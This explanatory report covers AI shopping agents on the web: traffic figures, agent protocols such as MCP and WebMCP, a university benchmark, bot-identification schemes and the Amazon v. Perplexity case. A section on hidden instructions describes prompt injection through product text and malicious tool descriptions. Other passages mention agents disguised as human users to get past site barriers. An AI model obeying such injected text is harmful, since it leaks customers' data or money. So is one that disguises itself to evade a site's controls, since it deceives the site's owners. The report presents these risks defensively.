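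These figures depend heavily on the definition of an agent. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks OpenAI's chatbot a question, produced 31.8% of AI-driven traffic in 2025. HUMAN Security can't have counted it as an agent, or the agents' share would have been far higher. A firm that did count it would put agents' share of AI-driven traffic at about a third. This may partly explain why Cloudflare gives agents such a prominent role, and it makes the two firms' growth rates hard to compare. Rzeczpospolita reports Cloudflare's figure for the growth of agent traffic as more than 1,700% in a year.

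Product and search pages received 77% of the traffic from the agents that HUMAN Security counted, and checkout pages received 2.3%. People also look at many products for each one they buy, so a low checkout share is normal. A visit to the checkout doesn't prove a purchase, so the figure shows that agents try to buy things but not how much they spend.

Both firms sell tools for managing bots, so they benefit from alarm about bots. In its press release, HUMAN Security (2026) urges organisations to adopt a "trust layer", the same term it uses to describe itself. Both firms also draw their data mainly from their own customers' sites. Agent traffic has probably grown a good deal since December 2025. Yang, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), says that much information is missing but the available data all point to more bot activity.

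OpenAI accounted for about 69% of the AI traffic in HUMAN Security's 2025 data, Meta for 16% and Anthropic for 11%. A shop that could reliably recognise and block these three companies' programs would stop about 96% of such requests.

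## Websites and services rebuilt for software agents

Agents are slow on web pages partly because the pages are designed for people. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025), Lù, Kamath and colleagues argue that, besides training better agents, researchers should help design interfaces specifically for them.

An agent can read a web page as a screenshot or as code. A screenshot is compact but omits hidden content, such as the options in a closed menu. The page's full code includes those options, but also much that only a browser needs, and can exceed a million tokens. At $2 per million tokens, reading a million-token page at each of 20 steps costs $40, which may be more than the price of the part the agent is buying, such as a drain pump.

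APIs have different drawbacks. Developers write them for other developers, and an API usually offers fewer actions than the web page does. A shop's API may have no way to sort products, for example. An agent with a powerful API key can also get past the password prompts and two-factor checks that would have stopped it on the page.

Lù and colleagues therefore propose an "agentic web interface". They offer no prototype, only six principles:

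- all sites should follow a common standard
- people should be able to pause an agent and change its task
- the interface should guard against malicious agents and malicious content
- an agent should receive the information it needs and nothing more
- the interface should not add to the site's computing load
- it should fit the systems that a site's developers already run.

A site owner could then let agents do more than the API allows but less than a customer can do on the page, and could make agents queue so they don't slow the site for people. Companies had already begun to build parts of this, though without a common plan. Buying a drain pump shows what each part does.

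### Plain text in place of a web page

The simplest change is to send the same facts without the layout. A product page surrounds a price and a delivery charge with menus, styling and pictures. Markdown is a way of marking headings and lists with ordinary characters, and in Markdown the whole page might shrink to this:

```
# Drain pump DP-40
- Price: €31.50
- Delivery: €4.90, two days
- In stock: 6
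```

Cloudflare sells a service of this kind, Markdown for Agents. Galilee, Papper and Galloni, who work on it, explain in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that each HTML tag uses tokens and takes up some of the limited text an agent's model can consider at once. They also report that well-behaved bots send billions of requests for pages that have not changed since the last visit. Plain text reduces the resources each of those visits uses, but the visits are still no more useful.

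This helps an agent read about the pump, but to buy it, the agent would still have to go back to the page and look for the order button.

### MCP: a list of tools and a way to call them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also covers the ordering. Anthropic launched it in November 2024 as a common way for agents to reach outside tools and data, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025), a history of software agents on the web.

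Suppose one of the pump shops runs an MCP server, a program that offers the shop's functions in the protocol's format. The program around the agent's model is the client. It first asks the server for a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the input the tool accepts:

```
{"name": "find_part",
 "description": "Look up a spare part by its number",
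 "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
   "properties": {"part_number": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["part_number"]}}
```

The model reads the entry and decides to use the tool. The client then sends the call:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_part",
            "arguments": {"part_number": "DP-40"}}}
```

Slightly shortened, the server's reply might be:

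```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"structuredContent":
   {"price_eur": 31.50, "delivery_eur": 4.90, "in_stock": 6}}}
```

To order, the agent calls another tool that creates a basket and returns an identifier for it. The model passes this identifier when it adds the pump to the basket. The maintainers recommend this arrangement on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to the next.

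If the shop wants the owner's consent before it charges her €36.40, the server replies with a request for input that includes the question. The client passes the question to the owner, then resends the original call with her answer.

Until July 2026, a client had to open a session before it could call anything. Each later request had to reach the machine that had opened the session, or else the shop's machines had to share their session records. The new version of the protocol removed sessions and put everything a server needs in each request, so any of the shop's machines can answer it. This helps an owner who runs many copies of an agent, because the shop can spread their requests over any number of machines. Each request also has a header that identifies the tool being called. A gateway can read this header without reading the body of the message, which lets the shop limit requests more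 precisely.

Services that use MCP can still show people a screen through an official extension, MCP Apps. The server sends a small interactive page, and the agent's software shows it to the user. The workshop owner could use one to compare pictures of two similar pumps before she chooses.

### WebMCP: tools inside the page

An MCP server is a separate program that the shop has to run. With WebMCP, the shop's ordinary web page registers tools in the customer's own browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes two ways to do this. A developer can add notes to an existing HTML form, or write a few lines of JavaScript along these lines:

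```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_basket",
  description: "Put a spare part in the customer's basket",
  inputSchema: { /* part number and quantity */ },
  async execute({ part_number, quantity }) { /* shop's own code */ }
});
```

The agent no longer has to work out which button adds the pump to the basket. The tool runs in the open page, so it uses the customer's existing login, and she can watch the pump appear. freshman.tech's tutorial *WebMCP* (2026) adds such tools to a small demonstration shop with 290 products. The agent searches with one tool, then passes the product's number to another, which adds the product to the basket.

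An agent can't find out which WebMCP tools a site has without visiting it. Chrome's developers designed WebMCP mainly for a browser with a person present, so it suits a customer who wants help with one errand better than a company that runs a thousand copies of an agent without a screen.

### NLWeb: one question, and an answer in shared terms

With MCP, every shop chooses its own names and formats. One shop may return "price_eur" and another "cost", in cents. NLWeb, which Microsoft proposed, adds a common way to ask. As Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) describe it in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, each site offers an "ask" tool that accepts a question in ordinary language. The agent might send "drain pump for a Miele dishwasher, under €40, in stock". The shop searches its own catalogue and answers in the terms of Schema.org, a public vocabulary for describing products, prices and much else:

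```
{"@type": "Product", "name": "Drain pump DP-40",
 "offers": {"@type": "Offer",
            "price": "31.50", "priceCurrency": "EUR"}}
```

The shop does more of the interpreting for the agent, which also gives the shop more influence over the result. If the agent asks for the best pump under €40, the shop can list the one with the highest profit margin first.

### A2A: handing part of the job to another agent

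Suppose the label on the old pump is unreadable, and the manufacturer runs an agent that identifies parts from photographs. The workshop's agent could consult it through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in April 2025. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (de Santana and Cortiz, 2026) lists A2A's main components as Agent Card, Skill, Task, Message and Artifact.

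The workshop's agent first reads the manufacturer's Agent Card, a file at a standard address that describes the agent and its skills. It then sends a message with the photographs and a question. The manufacturer's agent opens a task and might ask how many hoses the pump has. When it has finished, it delivers an artifact, in this case a part number. The workshop's agent can take the number to the four shops.

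A tool has fixed inputs and does one defined job, whereas another agent decides how to carry out a request, and the agent that sent the request may not be able to see how it does so. Delegation is also expensive, and may not be worth it for a €31.50 pump. de Santana and Cortiz cite findings that single agents use about four times as many tokens as chatbots, and groups of agents up to fifteen times as many.

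In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) expect much of the web to work through such exchanges. They still describe people as the "end users" and agents as "mid users" that navigate the web, which leaves open how closely people will watch the agents.

### The Mannheim experiment

Steiner and colleagues, at the University of Mannheim, timed agents on machine interfaces as well as on web pages. They set up four simulated shops with 4,421 offers for computer parts and other electronics, taken from real shops' web pages. They gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a certain processor, finding the cheapest white Xbox with enough storage, or ordering a product. Each agent ran on one of four models from 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

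The agents used four interfaces:

- **HTML:** the agent clicked links and filled in forms on the shops' pages, which it read as accessibility trees without screenshots.
- **Search index:** a search engine had already copied and indexed all the pages, and the agent queried the index without visiting the shops. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. For orders, the agent had separate functions.
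- **MCP:** each shop had its own server, with its own tool names and result format.
- **NLWeb:** each shop answered questions in Schema.org terms.

An agent completed a search task only if it returned exactly the right set of offers. Steiner and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of returned offers that are right and R is the share of right offers that the agent returned. If four offers are right and the agent returns three of them plus a wrong one, P, R and F1 are all 0.75, but the agent has not completed the task.

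The table gives averages over all four models. The last column divides the cost per task by the share of tasks completed.

| Interface | Completed | F1 | Tokens per task | Time per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | 291 s | $0.52 | $0.91 |
| Search index | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | 50 s | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | 62 s | $0.27 | $0.44 |
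| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | 53 s | $0.10 | $0.16 |

The agents were nearly five times as fast with MCP as with HTML, and a completed task cost half as much, but their completion rate rose by only five percentage points. Steiner and colleagues also give a second set of averages, which leads to much the same conclusion. In that set, the agents averaged 281 seconds and $0.49 with HTML, and 57 seconds and $0.25 with MCP.

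Agents saved time mainly by taking fewer steps, as the formula for an agent's time predicts. HTML agents needed 23 steps per task on average. MCP and NLWeb agents made four to six search queries, and needed at least four to search every shop once.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the interface. GPT-4.1 took 92 seconds on HTML, while GPT-5 took 94 seconds even through MCP because it reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4.1 on HTML was also the only combination to complete all 15 ordering tasks. With so few tasks, that may be luck, but it shows that agents could manage a checkout page made for people.

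The interfaces did not help equally with every kind of request. The next table shows average F1 scores by type of task. (The numbers of tasks that Steiner and colleagues list add up to 83 rather than 91.)

| Type of task | Tasks | HTML | Search index | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a specific product | 23 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Find products from a vague request | 19 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
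| Find the cheapest offer | 26 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fill a cart or place an order | 15 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Vague requests, such as finding processors that fit a given motherboard, stayed hard on every interface, and agents scored lower on them with MCP than with HTML. The workshop owner would be making this kind of request if she asked for "a pump that fits this machine" without giving a part number. With GPT-4.1, the MCP agents completed only 11% of the vague tasks. The best combination, GPT-5 with the search index, completed 74%.

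Many of the errors came after the agent had received the right information. In the analyzed runs with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the MCP agents returned 330 wrong products and missed 99 right ones. Steiner and colleagues attribute the wrong choices mostly to the agents' faulty reasoning and failure to follow requirements. A better interface can't correct those errors, though a newer model might.

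The agents also searched differently. HTML agents had to use the shops' own text search, while the others had a search that matches products by meaning. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from better search rather than from the interface, and a shop could add better search to its ordinary pages too. None of the agents reused the model's earlier work on the same text. Because nearly all the tokens were text that the agents read, doing so would have lowered costs, and probably saved HTML agents the most money.

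The simulated shops had no reason to turn an agent away. Nobody timed people on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether MCP agents would have beaten them. The fastest and cheapest interface, the search index, required no work from the shops, but their pages had to be open to a crawler. An index can also be out of date by the time an agent tries to buy the last item in stock.

### Instructions hidden in the data

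Prompt injection is the most serious weakness that the new interfaces share with the old ones. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its principal's. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

A dishonest seller could write in a product description that shopping assistants must send the buyer's address to a certain website to confirm the stock. A person who noticed this instruction would find it odd, but an agent might follow it. The seller could hide the instruction from people by putting it in white text on a white background on the shop's web page.

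Machine interfaces remove some of these openings. A price field that accepts only a number can't contain an instruction, but product descriptions and reviews are still free text. MCP and WebMCP also add a new opening, because the agent reads the tools' descriptions before it calls any tool. A malicious server could claim that its price lookup needs the customer's card number, or tell the agent to consult it before every purchase elsewhere. An agent connected to several shops reads all their tool descriptions together, so one malicious server can affect its dealings with the others.

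*Intent to Experiment*, Google's notice of its WebMCP trial, published by Chromestatus (2026), warns that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract sensitive information from an agent, and leaves the safeguards to the makers of agents. On 14 May, the day before the notice went out, members of the working group confirmed that they had not yet drafted a formal threat model, which sets out who might attack a system and how, according to minutes from the web standards body W3C (2026). Chrome for Developers has since published security guidance for tools and lets a site ask for the user's confirmation before a sensitive action such as a purchase.

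Confirmation protects the owner only if she reads what she confirms, and it brings back the wait for a person that the machine interface was supposed to remove. A spending limit is cruder but needs less of her attention. If the agent can spend no more than €50 and order deliveries only to the workshop, a successful injection may make it buy the wrong pump, but she would lose at most €50.

### Four tools named "search", and shops that would rather not

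Even honest services can be hard to combine. De Santana and Cortiz mention a survey of MCP servers that found 755 name collisions on the word "search". An agent connected to four shops may see four tools with that name, each taking different inputs. The model can usually tell them apart from their descriptions, but it has to read more text and will make some wrong tool calls. In the Mannheim experiment, NLWeb's shared vocabulary roughly halved token use compared with MCP but hardly changed accuracy.

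Many sites have little reason to offer agents anything, because they earn their money from advertising and need people to look at the page. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare's finding that by mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for each visitor it sent back. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers unless the site's owner permits them.

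That ratio describes a crawler that collects text, not an agent that shops. Galilee and colleagues warn site owners that if they block an agent trying to place an order, they are blocking a customer. They expect makers of software tools to welcome agents, while a publisher might admit only agents that pay for what they read.

Shops probably fall in between. All four that sell the drain pump would like the order, but one reveals its delivery charge only at the checkout, and presumably gains from customers who are too tired by then to start again. It would lose those sales if a tool returned the full price at once. The shops with the best offers have the most to gain from a machine interface, and the others may add one only when they start to lose orders without it. Lù and colleagues offer owners a different incentive: a purpose-built interface would spare their servers from serving full pages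 to agents. That appeals to a site that already gets many visits from agents and can't keep them out.

### The Semantic Web

An earlier attempt to make the web readable by machines met the same reluctance. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, proposed the Semantic Web with James Hendler and Ora Lassila. Site owners would label their data in formal languages and agree on ontologies, which precisely define terms and how they relate. A program could then conclude that a "drain pump" is a kind of "spare part" and that spare parts have prices. In the standard example, personal agents arranged a medical appointment by reasoning over data from several sites.

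By 2006, Berners-Lee and his colleagues had admitted that the idea was largely unrealised. Petrova and colleagues blame incentives more than technology. Labelling was expensive, and no business model covered the cost. The agents of the time could do little with the labels, so site owners who added them got few visits in return. Without labelled sites, nobody had much reason to build better agents. Formal reasoning also worked poorly on a web full of gaps and contradictions.

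The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, set up in 1996, had already tried to standardise the agents themselves. It defined a language in which every message had formal preconditions and intended effects. Its systems had to keep track of long conversations, which suited web servers poorly because they treat each request on its own. MCP's sessions caused a milder form of this problem until the maintainers removed them.

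The main difference today is that the model can interpret each site's own descriptions, so two shops don't have to agree on a definition of "price". Taking part is therefore much less work for a site, and Lù and colleagues expect coding agents to reduce that work further by writing the interface. Agents can also use sites that haven't been adapted for them, though more slowly. Unlike Semantic Web agents, they are therefore useful before most sites have adopted a standard.

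A language model that meets an undefined term guesses its meaning, usually correctly but sometimes not, whereas a formal reasoner would stop. MCP is easy to adopt because models act on loosely worded text, but prompt injection exploits the same behavior.

Schema.org labels are a part of the Semantic Web that survived. Petrova and colleagues note that more than 31% of web pages had them in 2016, and the share has grown since. NLWeb uses the Schema.org vocabulary for its answers, and Steiner and colleagues used the labels on real shops' pages to find products for their simulated shops. The incentives have changed less than the technology. Petrova and colleagues conclude that further progress depends less on protocol design than on the arrangements that standards bodies, regulators and payment networks are now making around those protocols.

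### Who has adopted the protocols, and who runs them

MCP is by far the best documented of these protocols, but most of the figures count downloads. In July 2026, the release notes of Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (packages of ready-made code). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the number above 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. Doolpa's *Model Context Protocol Hits 97 Million Monthly Downloads (March 2026)* (2026) counted only two of the kits, so comparing its lower figure with the others does not give a reliable growth rate.

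Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems often fetch a package again each time they build or test a program, while a service with a million users may need it only once. A figure from Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, is closer to real use. Its director of AI strategy, Austin Parker, says in the release notes that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its customers run each month. However, this figure comes from one company with technical customers, which was praising a product it has built on. Petrova and colleagues caution that their knowledge of recent developments comes largely from official announcements, which can't confirm the pace of adoption.

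WebMCP is much less advanced. In early October 2026 Chrome for Developers still described it as a proposed standard. Sites can join a trial that began with Chrome 149, and in May Google planned to make the feature generally available in version 157. At that time the makers of the engines behind Firefox and Safari had given no sign of support. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page offers a similar trial for its Edge browser, listed to end on 17 November 2026. Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) names Expedia, Booking.com, Shopify, Etsy, Instacart and Target among the companies experimenting with WebMCP, but that doesn't show how many orders agents place on their sites.

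The protocols also differ in who controls them. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Companies still do much of the work on MCP. Google says it led the push to remove sessions and worked with Hugging Face and others to found the working group that designed the change. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud providers and toolmakers announced support for the change within days, though several had helped test it beforehand.

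Frequent changes to the Model Context Protocol are a burden on small sites. The July release broke some existing software, although it also introduced a rule that the maintainers must give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. They plan to release a new version every six months, with the next two due on 30 March and 28 September 2027. A repair-parts shop with one part-time developer may prefer to wait, or to rely on its shop software supplier.

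*WebMCP* is a draft from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group, with one editor from Microsoft and two from Google. It is neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one. Anyone may implement these protocols without permission. But the companies that write most of the rules also sell agents, browsers or cloud services, and they are well placed to profit if agents do more of the world's shopping. Galilee and colleagues work for Cloudflare, which sells discovery, identity and payment services. They warn of a future in which a few companies own all three and everyone else has to go through them.

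## Telling people, welcome agents and unwelcome bots apart

A shop's site may block an agent that is able to use its interface. Site owners decide which programs to serve, but they have little information on which to base that decision. A request for a drain pump's page looks much the same whether it comes from a customer, an agent she has sent, or a rival shop's program that copies every price overnight.

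Even where a service has an API, a person usually has to open the account. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025), in *Beyond the Sum*, describe an imaginary entrepreneur who turns a sales dashboard into a small online business. To register a domain name, he fills in a form, chooses a password and types in a code sent to his phone. He has to go through similar steps to rent servers before his software can use these services without him.

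### robots.txt

The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner asks programs to stay away from certain pages. The convention dates from 1994. One of the pump shops might publish this:

```
User-agent: ExampleTrainingBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
```

In the first two lines, the shop asks one crawler to keep off the whole site, and in the last two it asks all other programs to keep off the checkout. The file doesn't reduce visitors' privacy, but it doesn't help the shop verify who is visiting either. A program can ignore it or give a different name. Bandara and colleagues call it an honour system and propose a successor, agents.txt, with rules that depend on an agent's purpose. With each request, an agent would state its identity, the person it represents and its purpose. Sites could then slow down heavy users instead of blocking all agents. However,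 a dishonest agent could state a harmless purpose, so the shop would still need some way to check.

### Rate limits and behavioural detection

Rate limits work without the visitor's cooperation. A site usually applies them to an account or a network address, so it learns how busy an address is but not who is using it. An operator with many addresses can spread its requests among them. The law professor Eric Goldman gives an example in his comments on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). In a 2007 case, the software company RMG relayed ticket brokers' purchase requests through a large set of addresses to avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. People who share an address, for example through an office network or a VPN, may reach the limit together even though none of them has done anything unusual.

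Behavioural detection uses signs such as mouse movements, typing rhythm and the order in which a visitor opens pages to estimate how likely the visitor is to be a program. To do this, the site has to watch everyone, including its human customers, and it will misjudge some of them.

It can also stop agents that the site wants to admit. According to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, the property site Zillow has acknowledged that its defences sometimes catch agents it permits. Walmart's human-verification checks also stopped Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Walmart is one of Muse's retail partners and said it had not intended the checks to stop the agent.

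Reuters ran into this in November, when it asked Muse to buy presents for five fictional relatives. Muse tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from Ulta, another partner, then gave up and bought one from Sephora (Reuters, *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). Ulta said its automated protections had blocked some of the requests. Meta denied that Ulta was blocking Muse. Both companies may be right if the software blocked Muse without anyone at Ulta deciding that it should.

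### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs. A correct solution shows only that someone or something could solve it.

Solving an older CAPTCHA is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported that an image-recognition model solved 100% of the picture challenges in Google's widely used system. They also found that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, so visitors give up some privacy to get through easily. Newer interactive puzzles were harder for AI agents. In the 2025 benchmark *Open CaptchaWorld*, people solved about 93% and the best agent, built on OpenAI's o3, solved 40%. Models have improved a good deal since then, and the gap may well have narrowed.

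Even a puzzle that no model could solve would not keep out an operator who pays people to solve it. CAPTCHAs are therefore hardest on honest agents. An agent whose maker has told it to leave these puzzles to the user has to stop and wait for her, while a less scrupulous competitor carries on. If the user is a workshop owner who is out repairing a dishwasher, the wait may be longer than the whole purchase.

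### Web Bot Auth: a signature from the operator

Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove which operator it belongs to. The operator creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its own domain. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so nobody who intercepts it can use it on another site or after it expires. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. Galilee and colleagues, whose employer Cloudflare supports the method, say that sites will no longer have to guess who a bot belongs to or put up with false names.

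The shop learns that the request came from someone who holds the operator's key. It doesn't learn who the customer is, whether she asked for the purchase, or whether the agent will behave well. This is good for the customer's privacy if she uses a large operator's agent, but if she runs her own agent and signs with her own key, every site she visits can recognise her.

The method fails if someone steals the key or if the operator lets anyone use its agent for anything. A small developer's signature may be valid, but a shop that has never heard of the developer has no reason to trust it. Identification also makes an agent easier to refuse, so an operator that expects a refusal may prefer to skip the signature and let its agent pass for a person.

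### Private Access Control Tokens: a reference from another site

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are meant to show that a visitor is in good standing with another site. Cloudflare announced them on 22 June 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. Sites that already have a relationship with a user would give her anonymous tokens, which her browser could present to other sites (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). Those sites could then do without CAPTCHAs, forced logins and tracking cookies. Galilee and colleagues expect agents to carry the tokens too.

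Tokens of this kind generally work through blind signatures. Suppose the workshop owner has bought tools from the same online shop for years:

1. Her browser picks a random number, disguises it mathematically and sends it to the tool shop.
2. The tool shop signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
3. The browser removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid for the original number.
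4. Her agent presents the number and the signature to a pump shop that has never dealt with her.

The pump shop can tell that the tool shop vouched for the visitor, but not who she is. The two shops couldn't identify her by comparing numbers either, because the tool shop never saw the number her agent presented. Her anonymity is weaker if the token shows who issued it and that issuer has only a few customers.

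The same anonymity makes abuse hard to trace. The rud.is post *The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) warns of token farming, in which people collect tokens to pass them on. Someone with 1,000 accounts at a careless issuer, each receiving 50 tokens a day, could sell 50,000 tokens daily. The issuer could see that someone was misusing its tokens but not which accounts they came from. It could require proof that each account belongs to a separate physical device, but the post objects that this would bring back the problem that led to the failure of Web Environment Integrity, an earlier Google plan to let sites check a visitor's device and software.

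The blog also lists legitimate visitors whom no issuer would vouch for, including archives, security researchers, and people who use the Tor network or a less common browser. How much this affects them depends on how many sites come to require tokens. Earlier versions did not spread far. According to Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)*, one appeared only in Apple's Safari browser, and another never won support from several browser makers. PACT starts with support from the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox.

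### Proof of personhood

PACT would let a site vouch for an agent's user without establishing that she is a distinct person. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a stronger credential in their 2024 paper *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer, such as a government office, would give each person at most one credential. The holder could show it to any number of services, and they could not link her activity across them, even if they pooled their records with the issuer's. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

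A service would learn that a visitor holds a credential and whether they have used it there before. It could then limit each person to one account, or permanently ban a cheater, without knowing anyone's name. This would be most useful against large numbers of fake accounts, whereas an online shop usually cares more about whether the payment is good.

World ID, the best-known system of this type, comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and converts the pattern of the iris into a code. If that code matches one already in the system, the person can't enrol again. Once enrolled, she uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that she is in the system without revealing who she is. The main privacy risk comes at enrolment, because she can't change her iris the way she could change a leaked password.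 Authorities in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered the project to stop collecting this data.

Such a credential proves that a person once enrolled, but not that she is the one using it now. She may want to lend it to her own agent, but she can also sell it. Press reports from 2023 described an online trade in World ID accounts. Unlike token farming, this trade is limited because each person has only one credential to sell. If a credential costs $30 and every copy of an agent needs its own, admitting a thousand copies costs $30,000, which might deter a spammer but not a well-funded company or government.

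A single issuer could enforce the limit of one credential per person, but it could also shut someone out of much of the internet. With five independent issuers, nobody would depend on any one of them, but each person might get five credentials.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site's operator may not want an agent there even when they know which agent it is and whom it is acting for. The most important court case about this concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can work inside a customer's Amazon account and place orders for her.

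Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon also alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened Amazon's advertising. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, it said that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertisements Amazon shows its users.

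Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. It had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" for the claim and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while the case continued. She followed the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals' 2016 ruling in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had entered Facebook accounts with their owners' consent, and the court held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop.

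The same appeals court paused Chesney's order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. According to the wire story carried by Stockopedia, he added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

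On 4 August the three judges threw out the order. They held that the Assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the technical facts they relied on. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next. The judges accepted that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and concluded that Perplexity had therefore not entered Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under a broader Californian law failed for the same reason. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, as McCarthy explains.

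The ruling covers only the hacking laws and this design, and the judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. An agent that runs in its operator's data centre sends its page requests from the operator's own machines, so the judges' reasoning may not apply to it.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

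By late 2026 Perplexity had defeated the ban, but it still faced Amazon's lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed parts of the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

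### Is the customer's permission enough?

Under the August ruling, a customer's permission may protect an agent's maker from a charge of hacking, but it doesn't oblige a shop to deal with the agent. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. They also didn't order Amazon to serve agents, so it can block them by technical means too.

Amazon began to block Meta's agent Muse on 20 September and told customers that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it can't see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

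The argument for the customer is that she could place the same order herself and has only chosen a different tool. Bandara and colleagues therefore want agents to inherit the access rights of the people they represent. The principle matters beyond shopping because, as the Knight Institute pointed out in a brief to the appeals court, journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that volunteers let into their accounts.

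Amazon compares Muse to a food-delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a company that plans to collect a commission on sales, as Meta does, but less convincing for a program that runs on the customer's own computer and fills in forms for her. Amazon's position is also a little awkward because its own Buy for Me feature buys products from other brands' websites, as Engadget notes.

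Security is a better reason for sites to insist on their own permission. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, said that some agents move money by using shared passwords and reading the bank's web pages. The bank blocks them where it can, and he warned that customers who hand over their passwords could be responsible for what the agent does. Sites also have reason to limit the number of visits, since a customer may reasonably send one agent to order a pump, but a thousand copies of that agent would put a heavy burden on the site.

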